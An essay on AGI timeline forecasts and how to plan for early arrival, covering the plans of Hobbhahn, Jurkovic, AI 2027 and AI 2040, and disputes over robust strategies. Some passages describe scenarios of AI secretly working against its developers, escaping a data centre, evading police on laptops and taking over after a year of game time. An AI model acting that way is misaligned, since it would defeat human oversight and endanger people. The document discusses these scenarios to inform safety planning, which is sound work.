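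In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research gave this a chance of about 6%, and proposed treating the forecast as clearly wrong if AI obviously can't automate AI research, most remote scientific work or most remote office jobs by the start of July 2027. It also worked out that, for the forecast to be on track, research engineers would have to be working about five times as fast by September 2026 as they would without AI. Kokotajlo guessed in August that AI made programmers about twice as fast, so Anthropic's forecast looked well behind schedule. METR's November findings make the forecast more plausible than it was in the summer, but the deadline is only seven months away.

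Even good forecasters will often seem wrong if people remember only the earliest year they mention. The hypothetical forecaster gives 2027 a 10% chance. If she warns the public about 2027 and her probabilities are exactly right, there is still a 90% chance that the year will pass without AGI. People who hear "10%" may also round it down to "it won't happen" or up to "it will", as a commenter on the 2028 essay feared.

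One way around this is to give a range in words. Ord suggests telling people that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. Another participant in the discussion proposed giving three numbers, the way American universities report the test scores of the students they admit. For the hypothetical forecaster, these would be a one in four chance by late 2028, an even chance by the end of 2030, and a one in four chance that it takes until the 2040s or never happens. Her version is easier to check but harder to remember than Ord's.

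Advocates for a delay have a special reason to state the conditions on their forecasts as well: if they succeed, AI will arrive later than they predicted and they will look wrong. A forecast such as "by 2030, unless governments or companies slow it down" avoids that problem, provided that they make it before the slowdown and can point to what caused it. They should also say in advance what would count as a miss, and admit it when one happens. Much of their case doesn't depend on a date. For example, an agent that breaks into a government website is a reason to test agents better, whether superintelligence is three or thirty years away.

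### Advocates for other causes

Advocates for other causes also have to decide how seriously to take short AGI timelines. One animal advocate used to work towards ending factory farming by 2100. Given a 50% chance of AGI within five to ten years, the advocate suggested a new main goal: ensuring by 2030 that advanced AI and the people who control it care about animals. The advocate also suggested keeping up some work for longer timelines.

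AI could either end factory farming or make it much worse. It might make meat substitutes so cheap that few people want the original. But if farming companies control AI and pursue a narrower kind of efficiency, they might use it to keep animals even more intensively, or to replace cows with fish, which would mean far more animals for the same amount of food. These changes could spread to millions of farms before campaigners could respond.

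The advocate would therefore put less into broad public education and more into reaching the people who make decisions about AI in places like the San Francisco Bay Area and Beijing. Other suggestions include adding text sympathetic to animals to models' training data. A commenter thought it would work better to persuade the people who run the later stage of training, in which human ratings shape a model's behaviour. The commenter didn't know whether that stage changes a model's real values or only the ones it professes, so this plan has the same unsolved problem as the rest of alignment.

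A funder of meat alternatives made a similar case to other donors in 2026, comparing AI with the 2024 US election. Health and climate donors knew that Donald Trump had about an even chance of winning, but few were ready when his government cut foreign aid and climate spending. The funder recommends asking what would hold a cause back if science suddenly sped up. Regulation may be the obstacle for meat grown from animal cells, since companies would still need permission to sell it even if AI solved many of the technical problems. Work on approval rules would then become more valuable, and some laboratory research could wait.

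Moving all of animal advocacy's money and staff to AI work would be a mistake, because much of that advocacy is worthwhile even if it doesn't finish before transformative AI arrives. If a campaign gets hens out of cages in 2028, they are better off in 2029 even if AI changes farming completely in 2030. Short timelines remove some of the campaign's later benefits, but not its early ones. Public education that helps only when today's schoolchildren are running governments loses far more, so it is the first place to look for money and staff to move.

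## Exploratory research on how to succeed if AI arrives soon

An American doctorate takes more than five years, a book takes about as long, and parts of the EU's AI Act will have taken seven. People who expect transformative AI sooner than that can use *exploratory research* to look for faster ways to have an effect. They search for workable plans and neglected options before anyone knows which questions to ask, and usually produce a plan, a scenario or a list of jobs nobody is doing.

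Few people do this research, and others can copy a good plan with almost no effort. Suppose a field has 100 people and three years left, and five of them spend the first year on exploratory research. That takes five person-years away from ordinary work. If they find a plan that makes everyone's work 10% more useful for the remaining two years, the field gains the equivalent of 20 person-years, so the search is worthwhile if it has at least a one in four chance of success. In a field of 1,000 people, the same search needs only a one in forty chance.

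The same arithmetic limits how long the search can take. If the five people need two years, they use ten person-years, leaving only 100 person-years of work to improve by 10%. The search would then have to be certain to succeed just to break even. The gain is also much smaller if most people never hear of the plan or don't believe in it.

### From disentanglement research to nearcasts

Carrick Flynn, who recruited staff for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made an early version of this case in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017). EA Forum's *Disentanglement research* credits him with coining that term for work on subjects where even the main concepts, questions and methods are unclear. His model for such work was the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Flynn thought confusion about strategy was holding up almost everything else because, for example, nobody could say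 whether a national AI laboratory was a good idea. He therefore thought a little progress could create useful work for dozens or hundreds of other people.

Very few people did such research full-time. Flynn had tried it without success and couldn't explain what made someone good at it, so the only reliable sign of talent he knew was having done it well before. He advised most others to build skills and get into influential positions until it became clearer which strategies would help. If AGI is five years away, waiting could use up most of that time, and legislators in Brussels and California have already acted. Flynn has since marked the essay as no longer endorsed.

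In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, listed research questions that people could start on straight away. He also introduced *nearcasting*, or answering strategic questions on the assumption that transformative AI arrives soon, in a world much like today's. In one nearcast, a fictional company called Magma expects to be able to build transformative AI within a year. It has between six months and two years to reduce the danger before a competitor is likely to deploy its own. These details turn the question of how to align AI into the more concrete one of what Magma should do in the next few months.

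### A plan for a fixed date

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, set himself a similar problem in *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025). He imagined an AI company telling him that it would build AGI by 2027 and follow any plan he gave it that caused no more than three months' delay. He assumed that companies would still build AI roughly as they do today, with no breakthrough in alignment. He also expected no major laws or treaties, though governments might make some of the companies' voluntary commitments compulsory.

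On those assumptions, he thought success required that nobody steal the model and that the first AI to greatly speed up alignment research not be secretly working against its developers. His plan has two layers. The first contains technical measures he considers indispensable for monitoring models, limiting the harm they can do, testing them and keeping them secure. The second contains things he considers important but would give up first, such as long-term research, openness about safety plans, and a culture in which staff are expected to point out dangers.

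Most of these jobs are for the AI companies. Hobbhahn doubted that they could develop a strict enough safety culture in time, so he mainly wanted their leaders to agree on what evidence would make them pause, and then to look for that evidence. He proposed less for outsiders, but suggested that researchers might write 100 project proposals for AI systems to carry out later.

A reader, Akash, replied that Hobbhahn had assumed governments wouldn't react in time, and so had left out a lot of the work that might make them react. A plan centred on government would include demonstrations of dangerous abilities, well-rehearsed briefings for senior officials, and advice for companies that fall far behind the leader. Hobbhahn said he would love to see someone write it. Another commenter pointed out that Hobbhahn's plan ends with the first aligned AGI and doesn't cover what happens when somebody else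 steals or reproduces it. A third objected to his claim that leaving out any part of the first layer would very likely be catastrophic. Hobbhahn conceded this and said he had meant that the risk would be higher than humanity should accept.

His political assumptions have held up well. California's SB 53 made a voluntary commitment compulsory, much as he had guessed, and no treaty exists. OpenAI's August pause lasted two weeks and Anthropic's current delay is at least six weeks, so three months still looks like a reasonable guess at the delay a company will accept. He also expected that by 2026 AI would sometimes do research good enough for a leading machine-learning conference. That looks optimistic after graders rejected both papers that AI agents wrote for Kirgis and colleagues, though two papers are too few to rule out occasional successes.

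### Year-by-year scenarios

*Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (Nikola Jurkovic, 2024) describes a scenario year by year, which can help show what to do first. It draws on workshops with about 50 participants and assumes a median of late 2027 for AGI, defined as AI that can do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022. In the scenario, AI handles most two-hour programming tasks by the end of 2025 and tasks of several days by the end of 2026. The US government then takes tight control of the AI companies, and from 2027 AI does most of the work inside them.

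Jurkovic expected outsiders to lose most of their influence at that point, so he told people to seek jobs at the few organisations that would matter. He advised applying immediately instead of spending a year elsewhere to gain credentials. Researchers who stayed outside, he said, should multiply the importance of a project by the chance that someone inside a company would use it. His rule of thumb was to ask whether the company's staff would share it on their internal chat. Because he expected employees to need security clearances, he also advised against drugs, debt and unnecessary foreign contacts.

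He also listed what was still missing. Companies had no public plan for which research they would assign to AI agents or how much computing power safety work would get. Nobody had a plan ready for nationalising the companies either, so officials without the right expertise might have to write one in a hurry.

Events moved more slowly than in the story. In September 2026 the government obtained only a voluntary accord. In February 2026 Jurkovic moved his median forecast to the end of 2029 because AI had affected the world less than he expected, but he stood by his recommendations. Most of them still apply with a two-year delay. The claim that outsiders would soon be irrelevant has held up less well, since METR changed prominent forecasts as late as November 2026, although it had access to Anthropic's data. One reader doubted that AI would automate research soon after it could do remote work,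 because models still struggled with the low-level code that much research involves.

*AI 2027* applies the same method in far more detail. Because it describes events month by month, it has to specify who does what and when, which makes contradictions easier to spot. The team also runs tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July, Daniel Kokotajlo says they have run about 100. The players usually race one another, and after roughly a year of game time AI could easily take over if it were misaligned. Leaders often change course abruptly after an incident, such as an AI escaping from a data centre, but usually too late. Several games ended with most data centres shut down, a secret government project running on smuggled chips, and a rogue AI moving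 from laptop to laptop to avoid the police.

Exercises like these are good for finding situations nobody has prepared for. They are weak evidence of how likely those situations are, because whoever plays the AI decides whether it is misaligned, and some of the games were part of the research for *AI 2027*.

Detail can also mislead readers. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes the objection that a long scenario mixes description, prediction and recommendation into one story, and that its detail creates a false sense of coherence. The AI Futures Project answers that planning is valuable even though no plan will unfold as written. Writing several stories can reduce the problem. *Advanced AI possible futures*, by the European think tank CFG, has five scenarios that differ mainly in how fast AI improves and how many organisations control it, each with two endings and a list of assumptions.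 But ten endings are harder to remember than one, and *AI 2027*, which tells a single story, reached millions of people, including Vice President Vance.

### Plans graded by political will

A single scenario also depends on an assumption about how much governments and companies will do about the risk, which is very hard to predict. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt sorted plans by how much political will they need. His Plan A requires enough for a strong international agreement, and Plan B requires an American government determined to protect its companies' lead. Plan C requires only a leading company that is willing to use up its lead working on safety. Plan D is for a small group of worried employees at a company that mostly isn't worried.

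Greenblatt later co-wrote *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's long-range plan, which uses similar letters for the choices facing an American president in 2028 or 2029. Kokotajlo explained them in the interview:

| Plan | What the United States does | Time gained for safety |
|---|---|---|
| D, "default" | Lets companies race as fast as they can | None |
| C, "burn the lead" | Regulates, but only as far as its lead over China allows | A few months |
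| B | Does the same, and also tries to hold back Chinese AI, possibly by sabotage | The lead, plus any delay it can impose on China |
| A | Makes a verified deal with China to slow down | About ten years |
| S, "shut it all down" | Agrees with China to stop | As long as the agreement lasts |

This grading helps people prepare for different amounts of cooperation. An engineer at an AI company can work on safeguards that take only weeks to install, in case the company allows no more time than that, while a policy analyst works on the terms of a deal.

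Rough numbers show why both are worth doing. The AI Futures Project gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it happens, and he thinks that under current conditions humans are more likely than not to lose control of AI. If the chance of Plan A is 10%, and the risk is 15% with it and 50% without it, then raising the chance of Plan A by one percentage point cuts the overall risk by 0.35 points. A safeguard that lowers the risk by one point, but only if Plan A doesn't happen, cuts the overall risk by 0.9 points, as much as making Plan A about 2.6 points more likely. So even someone who considers every other plan terrible has good reason to improve them.

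*AI 2040* labels its five plans with letters, which can obscure the continuous range of options between them. In the discussion under the announcement, one participant described a variant between Plans A and S that would restrict the supply of computing power much more heavily and might gain 15–30 years. Another asked why the shutdown plan didn't include making people more intelligent, which might be the best use of the extra decades. An author replied that the team had worked out all the alternatives in less detail than Plan A, and doubted that human enhancement was as important as the commenter thought.

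### A full international plan

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) presents its recommendation as a story in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Both countries ban rapid self-improvement by AI, make the research in their largest data centres public, and let other companies and countries catch up.

Under the proposal, the two countries would also make their progress reversible, so that the computing power built up during the slowdown couldn't speed up a new race if the deal collapsed. Each would build new data centres where the other could destroy them without starting a war. The United States might build in Mongolia, for example, and China in Canada. If the deal broke down, both countries would return to roughly where they had started.

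The deal has to work even if each side expects the other to cheat. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of the plan's text, explains that this is possible because only a few companies can design or make advanced chips, and most chips are in data centres too big to hide. The team estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That would give the two countries about a decade to make AI safe. In the mid-2030s they would pause at AI about as capable as top human experts, keep it in guarded data centres, and set enormous numbers of copies to work on alignment.

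The plan's main assumption, as Astral Codex Ten acknowledges, is that America makes only good decisions while other countries follow their own interests. But the plan includes work that people can start before any president agrees to it. Kokotajlo wants hardware engineers to build monitoring devices, and kits that let a data centre serve customers but not train large models. He estimates that the first equipment would cost billions of dollars, but less than ten billion. He wants policy staff to work on tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and hiring AI experts into government. He also suggests requiring companies to use at least 80% of their computing power to serve customers, leaving at most 20% for research.

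*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes, so two governments that disagree about safety can only argue or destroy each other's data centres. The omission is serious because the two countries would be judging unfamiliar research under great pressure and would often disagree. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better design.

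A commenter on the announcement worried that researchers might discover a method efficient enough to run dangerous AI on ordinary hardware. He wanted to restrict publication, which is nearly the opposite of the plan's recommendation. An author replied that the plan already slows research on algorithms, and that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that if American and Chinese inspectors both learned of such a method, both governments could still use it secretly.

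On the AI Futures Project's blog, a reader argued that China might run a secret project even with little hope of winning, because the deal would slow America down anyway. Another reader found permanent government monitoring of computing as frightening as superintelligence.

Kokotajlo has changed his mind and would now have the United States regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match it, partly because China would take the offer more seriously. The other reason is that the deal in the story doesn't start until 2029, while in July his median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028.

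### Working backwards from December 2029

The table assumes that transformative AI arrives in December 2029 and that the president who takes office in January 2029 wants a deal like this. It works backwards from the arrival. It allows two years for the monitoring devices, which is the upper end of Astral Codex Ten's estimate. It allows six months for installing them, the lower end of Kokotajlo's range of 6 to 18 months for a crash programme. It also assumes that the law takes as long as New York's RAISE Act did. The other durations are guesses.

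| Task | Who does it | Months | Finished by the end of | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the monitoring and fix its faults | Inspectors from both countries | 3 | December 2029 | October 2029 |
| Install the devices in data centres | Companies and inspectors | 6 | September 2029 | April 2029 |
| Negotiate and sign the deal | Both governments | 2 | March 2029 | February 2029 |
| Hold unofficial talks on possible terms | American and Chinese experts | 12 | January 2029 | February 2028 |
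| Hire officials who understand AI hardware | US government | 12 | January 2029 | February 2028 |
| Design and make the devices | Engineers | 24 | March 2029 | April 2027 |
| Pass and apply a law limiting computing power for AI research | Congress | 22 | January 2029 | April 2027 |
| Draft the law and decide what the devices must detect | Think tanks and exploratory researchers | 3 | March 2027 | January 2027 |

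The exploratory work comes first and has to start in January 2027, almost three years before the assumed arrival. It can't take longer than three months, because the engineers need to know what to build. Two months would be far too short for official negotiations if experts from both countries hadn't already spent a year on the terms.

The law is the least likely step, since President Trump opposes slowing AI down and could veto it. Without the law, the next president would have less to show China, but the work on devices and the unofficial talks could continue. Kokotajlo points out that if the devices are late, inspectors could visit data centres and check that the chips are switched off. That needs no new technology, but it would cut off every paying customer until the monitoring was ready.

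The schedule has almost no slack. If each of the eight tasks had a 90% chance of finishing on time, and delays were independent, the chance of all eight finishing on time would be only 43%. AI could also arrive before the monitoring is due to start at the end of September 2029. The hypothetical forecaster from earlier gives a 37% chance that it will have arrived by then, and Kokotajlo's July median implies a more than 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated by then. If AI arrived in December 2028, work on the devices would have had to start by April 2026, and the new president would take office too late.

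This is a good reason to begin with the tasks that would be useful even without a deal. Officials who understand AI hardware can also enforce export controls or assess a company's safety claims, whereas a draft treaty has few other uses.

### What companies have published since

Hobbhahn wanted companies to explain their plans to their own decision-makers first, then to outside experts under confidentiality agreements, and finally to the public. He thought the companies' published safety frameworks were a good start but not nearly detailed enough. He wanted to know what each company was assuming, how much risk it would accept and what would make it stop.

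Companies have made some progress in involving outside experts. Anthropic gave METR the kind of access Hobbhahn had in mind, but METR was measuring how much AI had accelerated research. That is only one of the things an outsider needs to know to judge a safety plan.

More material is public than in January 2025, including the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires. In April 2025, Google DeepMind published a paper of more than 100 pages on its technical approach to AGI safety. The paper set out the assumptions behind the approach, as Hobbhahn had asked, but it was a research agenda without a schedule.

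Amodei's proposed waiting period and OpenAI's proposed cap on intelligence address the period Hobbhahn was most worried about, but both are mainly suggestions for binding, industry-wide rules. A company's plan would also cover what it will do without such rules. Anthropic has come closest to such a plan with its conditional training delay, although it decides for itself whether its security is good enough to resume. Moving engineers to safety work commits real resources, but it leaves open Jurkovic's question about how much computing power automated safety researchers will get.

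It is hard to tell whether exploratory research caused any of this. The incidents of 2026 gave companies strong reasons to act, and SB 53 grew out of a report the governor requested. The effect on other planners is easier to see. Hobbhahn hoped somebody would fund a prize for the best plan, and in July 2025 a forum post announced a contest for better AGI safety plans and linked to his post. Jurkovic says many people mentioned his essay to him in person, and he thinks it helped them with career decisions. These results are useful, but much smaller than a change in what an AI company does.

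### Whether another plan would help

In a plan for a fast-moving technology, the parts that depend on a date need revising more often than the parts that depend on lasting facts, such as how few companies can make advanced chips. Jurkovic's median forecast moved by two years in about fourteen months, but his advice to apply directly for important jobs remained sound.

A wrong timeline matters more when a plan includes burdensome restrictions. Astral Codex Ten concedes that if AI brings only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, it is wrong about everything and none of the plan really matters. A reader replied that the plan could do harm in that case, since slowing AI would delay useful inventions for no reason. Building monitoring devices early but leaving the limits off until AI passes an agreed threshold would avoid most of that harm.

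Another objection is that the people in charge will ignore whatever outsiders write. A participant in an *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that a document with such strange ideas would persuade politicians. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi expects that most people will never read the plan and will reduce it to a few sentences, starting with slowing AI down and making a deal with China. He doesn't endorse the plan, but he thinks its details deserve serious work.

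If he is right about how people will read it, planners should make those few sentences good advice by themselves. They also need a separate version for each person who has to act, since an official doesn't need the history of the 2030s to write a rule on tracking chips. Planners who have never worked in a ministry or an AI company should show their drafts to someone who has, because an insider can often see within minutes that a proposed step is impossible. In the tabletop exercises, players often reversed course after an incident, which gives some hope that leaders will eventually want a plan. But the reversal usually came so late that only measures prepared in advance could have helped.

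The hardest objection to answer is that the field already has enough plans and too few people carrying them out. Michael Dickens thinks people in the field write too many reports, and seven of the eight tasks in the schedule above are mostly execution. The bottleneck Flynn described has largely shifted to execution since 2017. An engineer who has read *AI 2040* would probably do more good by building a prototype monitoring device than by writing a rival plan.

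Some of the missing work could still be finished in weeks or months. Nobody in the discussion of Hobbhahn's plan had written out the government-centred version that Akash described. *AI 2040* invites someone to design a better way for countries to settle disputes. A first draft of that procedure might be ten pages long, and on the schedule above, the American and Chinese experts would need it by February 2028.

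## Whether standard strategies hold up across timelines

Working backwards from December 2029 is useful only if a different arrival date would call for different work. Some people doubt that it would, in which case nobody needs a forecast to choose a project. Toby Ord argues that because the date is so uncertain, people should spread their efforts over many possible dates, which requires a forecast of the whole range. Ryan Greenblatt thinks work aimed at early arrival is also useful if AI comes late, so people can plan for early dates even if they consider them unlikely. All three views can sound like reasons to carry on as usual, but their premises differ and so does the advice that follows from them.

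### The same actions whatever the date

Miles Brundage (2022), who then worked on policy at OpenAI, argued in *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated* that the right actions mostly don't depend on timelines. He listed things that need to improve as fast as possible in any case, including the assessment of risks from AI systems, coordination among developers, regulation, basic safety research and the supply of competent people in companies and governments. Much of this work has more than one justification. For example, assessing today's systems can prevent harm now and gives people practice for the next generation.

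Brundage also doubted that forecasts help people prepare. He and his colleagues had been confident that AI would get much better at language and images between 2020 and 2022. Expecting this helped them only a little, because when each system appeared, somebody still had to examine it and coordinate with other organisations. He made an exception for extreme differences in timelines, such as one year versus a hundred.

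Carl Shulman replied that dates matter a lot for very expensive projects. If the chance of AGI within ten years doubles, a funder can justify spending twice as much on a result that is useful only if AGI comes in that period. That could decide whether to finance an AI laboratory or how much to spend on politics. Brundage partly agreed and said he would probably mention this as a prominent counterexample if he rewrote the essay.

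The argument is weakest as a guide to planning. Every action it lists may be worth taking, but someone with one career has to choose among them, and an organisation with ten staff has to decide how many to assign to each. A forum writer who automates office work for an engineering consultancy defended a similar view, pointing out that concentrated power, destructive technologies and reckless competition are already problems with weaker AI, so they need attention even if AGI takes 30 years. But the writer accepted that timelines affect how urgently people should act and how they should divide their resources, which covers most of what a planner has to decide.

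Brundage's advice later became much more urgent. In *Time's Up For AI Policy* (2024), he told people who could improve AI governance to do it "now or in the next few months", instead of planning to have an impact years later. Anyone who followed that advice would not have started a doctorate. He has also changed his mind about forecasting. He still thinks many policy actions are fairly independent of the exact date, but he now believes that most policymakers won't act unless they see the situation as urgent, so somebody has to make a credible case that it is.

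He gave several reasons for hurrying, including the first acts of the new Congress and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The EU's rules for those models began to apply eight months after he wrote, but Congress still hasn't passed a law on the most advanced AI. No one could have told from a single AGI forecast which of these two deadlines was real.

### Useful on every timeline, but not sufficient

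Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 405* (2025) that the "no regret" actions he had been recommending would almost certainly not be enough if powerful AI arrived in late 2026 or 2027. These are actions that are useful whether powerful AI arrives in 2030 or 2040. His examples were independent testing of AI systems, government monitoring of AI's effects on the economy, investment in chips and electricity, and better security at the leading developers.

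He gave three examples of more extreme actions that might help in that case, each with a cost if the early date turned out to be wrong:

- Much stricter security would make hackers and disloyal employees less dangerous. It would also make life unpleasant for staff and slow down progress, and companies might eventually react by abandoning it.
- Compulsory testing before release would add friction to development and could provoke a political backlash, as California's vetoed 2024 bill on AI safety had done.
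- Dramatic demonstrations of a particular misuse might get policymakers to act. If the misuse never happened, people would take later warnings less seriously, and a demonstration could also give somebody the idea.

A *robust strategy* does acceptably well across all credible arrival dates. Clark's no-regret actions never do much harm, but he says they don't do acceptably well if AI arrives very early. So a plan limited to actions that everybody can agree on, whatever their timelines, may not be robust.

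Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes how Anthropic and other safety advocates followed such a plan, concentrating on measures that kept options open, such as transparency laws, export controls on chips and data on AI's effects on jobs. Amodei writes that these "are not enough" and now wants the law to require independent tests of the most powerful models for four kinds of danger. Clark had called compulsory testing extremely costly in March 2025, but by 2026 it had become his own company's policy position.

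Amodei justifies the change by pointing to clearer evidence of the risks, not a revised timeline. In 2023 and 2024, he says, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so a binding law might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the worst dangers. He thinks the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview have since removed much of the doubt. Waiting for such evidence is reasonable, but it delays action, and he worries that policymakers' first steps are at least a year behind the technology.

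Suppose a state with no AI law passes a transparency law at California's pace of 12 months and then a testing law at New York's pace of 22 months. The testing law takes effect after 34 months, and the hypothetical forecaster gives it a 62% chance of doing so before transformative AI arrives. Starting with the testing law raises that chance to 75%. The difference of about 13 percentage points is worth accepting if the first law makes the second much better, but not if legislators already know what to test for.

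### An 18-month rule for alignment research

John Wentworth applied the insensitivity argument to technical research in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (2022). He estimated that building, testing and deploying the best available idea for aligning AI would take about 18 months, and probably less than six months if all went well. Until AI is that close, he argued, researchers should work on understanding the problem and finding better ideas, whether AI is ten years away or a hundred. For recruitment and training, he thought timelines would start to affect strategy when AI was about five years away.

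One reader thought the 18-month gap was a reason to care about timelines. If AI might arrive soon, a funder could pay engineers to shorten the gap by building today's best idea into working models, which would waste money if AI were far off. The reader also objected that "finding better ideas" isn't a single activity, since many ideas are worth developing only if there is time to finish them. Wentworth answered that timelines matter when there is a real chance of AI arriving within about 18 months, and that he had never said they don't matter at all. He pointed out that most forecasters in 2022 were very confident AI wouldn't arrive that soon.

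They no longer are. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and even the hypothetical forecaster gives transformative AI a 19% chance of arriving in the 18 months from January 2027. Someone who fully accepted Wentworth's rule in 2022 should therefore now put some effort into preparing the best current methods for use. The same goes for his five-year limit on training, since the forecaster gives a 54% chance of arrival by the end of 2031.

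Another dispute in the same discussion was about what kind of AI to expect, since a method for looking inside today's language models might not work on a different design. Wentworth agreed that the design matters a lot but considered it a separate question from the date. The two are hard to separate, because nobody would have time to invent and scale up a very different design if AGI arrived in 2028, while by 2045 somebody may well have done so. Research tied to current models is therefore more likely to be useful if AGI arrives early, even if the researcher has no opinion about dates.

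### Planning across a wide range of dates

Ord accepts that the date matters. In *Broad Timelines*, he first argues that because well-informed people with different kinds of evidence disagree by decades, it would be overconfident to assume that one's own group is right. Most of these experts also have wide distributions themselves. Ord's 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred.

He then argues that a government has to prepare for several dates at once. It can't choose its favourite date from the credible range, just as a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't. It also can't wait until the uncertainty is gone, because by then only crude emergency measures will be left.

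Preparing for AGI to arrive late changes which work to do, as well as how fast to do it. In nine years, today's leading AI companies could be bankrupt, and high unemployment could have changed what voters want from AI policy. Ord would therefore consider plans that are impossible today and put less effort into ones tailored to current politics. He would also be less willing to compromise his values to please people now in power, and spend less time on daily AI news.

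The step most open to doubt is the inference that work should be spread across many possible AGI arrival dates because the date is uncertain. If work on early arrival did ten times as much good as work on late arrival, however many people did it, everyone should work on early arrival even if its probability were only 20%. Spreading makes sense if each additional person working on one date adds less than the last, which is probably true but needs its own evidence.

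It's also hard to know how existing work is divided between short and long timelines. Ord suspects that governments and universities prepare too little for early arrival, while people who specialise in AI risk may prepare too little for late arrival, but he isn't sure because nobody can see the full range of work. Michael Dickens disagrees about the specialists. He says he has seen almost no research on how to solve problems beyond alignment if AI comes soon. Both could be right, since a researcher can talk constantly about short timelines and still choose a topic that needs twenty years. A survey of current projects and their lead times would do more to settle this dispute than another timeline forecast.

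The equal weight Ord gives to different experts is a smaller problem. Forecasters who expected fast progress have done better recently, and he was writing before METR's November report. These two facts could justify moving probability towards earlier dates, but ruling out later dates would take far better evidence.

### Whether early work transfers better than late work

In his reply to Ord, Greenblatt said that work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful, and does little harm, if AI comes late. Work aimed at late arrival tends to be less useful if AI comes early. An engineer who makes a model harder to steal in 2027 has learned how to protect the models of 2037. But if AI arrives in 2027, someone halfway through founding a university department may have nothing to offer. If this is generally true, people who are unsure when AI will arrive should prepare for it to come early.

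Much of the evidence supports Greenblatt. The safety frameworks that companies wrote for their own use became the basis for California's law, and direct research trains people who can later switch topics. But his claim that work aimed at early AGI does little harm is doubtful for the measures that very short timelines make attractive. All three of Clark's extreme actions could leave the field worse off if AGI came late. Greenblatt says that people working on early arrival should think about such effects, though he doesn't consider them a big problem.

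A strategy that keeps more of its value across timelines can also lose just as much when the timing is wrong. Suppose a set of briefings is worth 10 if AI arrives early and 3 if it arrives late, while a doctorate is worth 12 if AI arrives late and 1 if it arrives early. The briefings keep 30% of their value when the timing is wrong, and the doctorate keeps only 8%. Yet choosing the briefings when AI arrives late gives up 9 relative to the doctorate, and choosing the doctorate when AI arrives early gives up 9 relative to the briefings, so anyone deciding between them still needs to know whether early or late arrival is more likely.

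One advantage of planning for early AGI is that people who prepared for 2028 can still change their plans in 2030 if it hasn't arrived, as long as they have kept enough money, health and credibility to start again. People who prepared for 2040 can't go back and prepare differently if AGI arrives in 2028.

### When early arrival justifies a risky project

Siméon Campos thought it 75% likely that the best strategies have more variance if AGI arrives before 2030, meaning that they can turn out much better or much worse than expected. His example was a funder who badly wants an organisation to exist but has found founders who are good rather than ideal. The funder should wait for better founders if AGI is far away, but should probably fund the available ones if it is close.

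The on-time formula gives a rough threshold for funding the available founders instead of waiting for ideal ones. Suppose the organisation needs two years to have any effect and the ideal founders would appear in two years. On the hypothetical forecaster's numbers, an organisation founded today has a 72% chance of being on time, and one founded in two years has a 50% chance. She should therefore fund the available founders if they would achieve at least 69% as much as the ideal ones. On Ord's timeline, the threshold is about 90%.

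A commenter on Campos's essay was extremely worried about advice to take more risks. The commenter argued that such risks look good mainly to people who are far too sure of one date, because the gains if AI comes early don't make up for the losses if it doesn't. The commenter also said that moving a median by two years changes the probability of AGI by any given year by only a few percentage points. That is roughly right for a wide distribution like Ord's, where the change is at most about ten points, but wrong for a narrower one. If the hypothetical forecaster made all her dates two years later, her probability of AGI by the end of 2030 would fall from 50% to 28%.

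Campos replied that funders should use the whole distribution of arrival dates, and that he wanted them to support some work suited to a late arrival, such as AI safety in China. But he thought planning for every date was too demanding for individuals and most organisations, so they should choose a year by which to solve their part of the problem. He also admitted that taking more risks isn't good advice for everyone, but he had included it because he thought people in AI governance were too cautious.

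Part of this dispute comes from using one word for two kinds of risk. Funding imperfect founders mostly risks money and time, while a loud campaign that predicts disaster by 2028 also risks other people's credibility. A campaign that did 10 units of good if AI arrived before January 2029 and 4 units of harm otherwise would break even at a 29% chance of early arrival. Daniel Kokotajlo's distribution from March gave 28%, which would have made the campaign almost neutral, and on Ord's 10% it would do clear net harm. The campaign looks worthwhile on the November forecasts, but only if the estimate of harm is right.

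The commenter also mentioned the *unilateralist's curse*. When many groups can each take a risky action without the others' consent, the group that most overestimates its benefits is likely to go ahead. If ten groups consider a harmful campaign, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly thinking it a good idea, there is an 89% chance that at least one launches it. Short timelines don't weaken this argument. A group planning something that could hurt the whole field should still ask a few others first, which takes only days.

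### Four projects and three arrival periods

Suppose one person can spend the next several years writing rapid briefings, doing a doctorate, building the field by recruiting and training others, or developing and promoting an exploratory plan. The table gives invented scores for how much good each would do if AI arrived in each of three periods. The scores assume that briefings matter most while few others are prepared, that the doctorate and the recruits take years to become useful, and that a plan needs some time to spread but eventually goes out of date.

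| Project | Before January 2029 | January 2029 to January 2037 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid briefings | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Doctorate | 1 | 5 | 12 |
| Field-building | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Exploratory plan | 7 | 9 | 5 |

Kokotajlo's March distribution gives the three periods 28%, 48% and 24%. Interpolating between Ord's published points gives roughly 10%, 38% and 52%. Kokotajlo and Ord forecast slightly different milestones, but that matters little for this example. Each expected value below is the sum of the scores multiplied by their probabilities.

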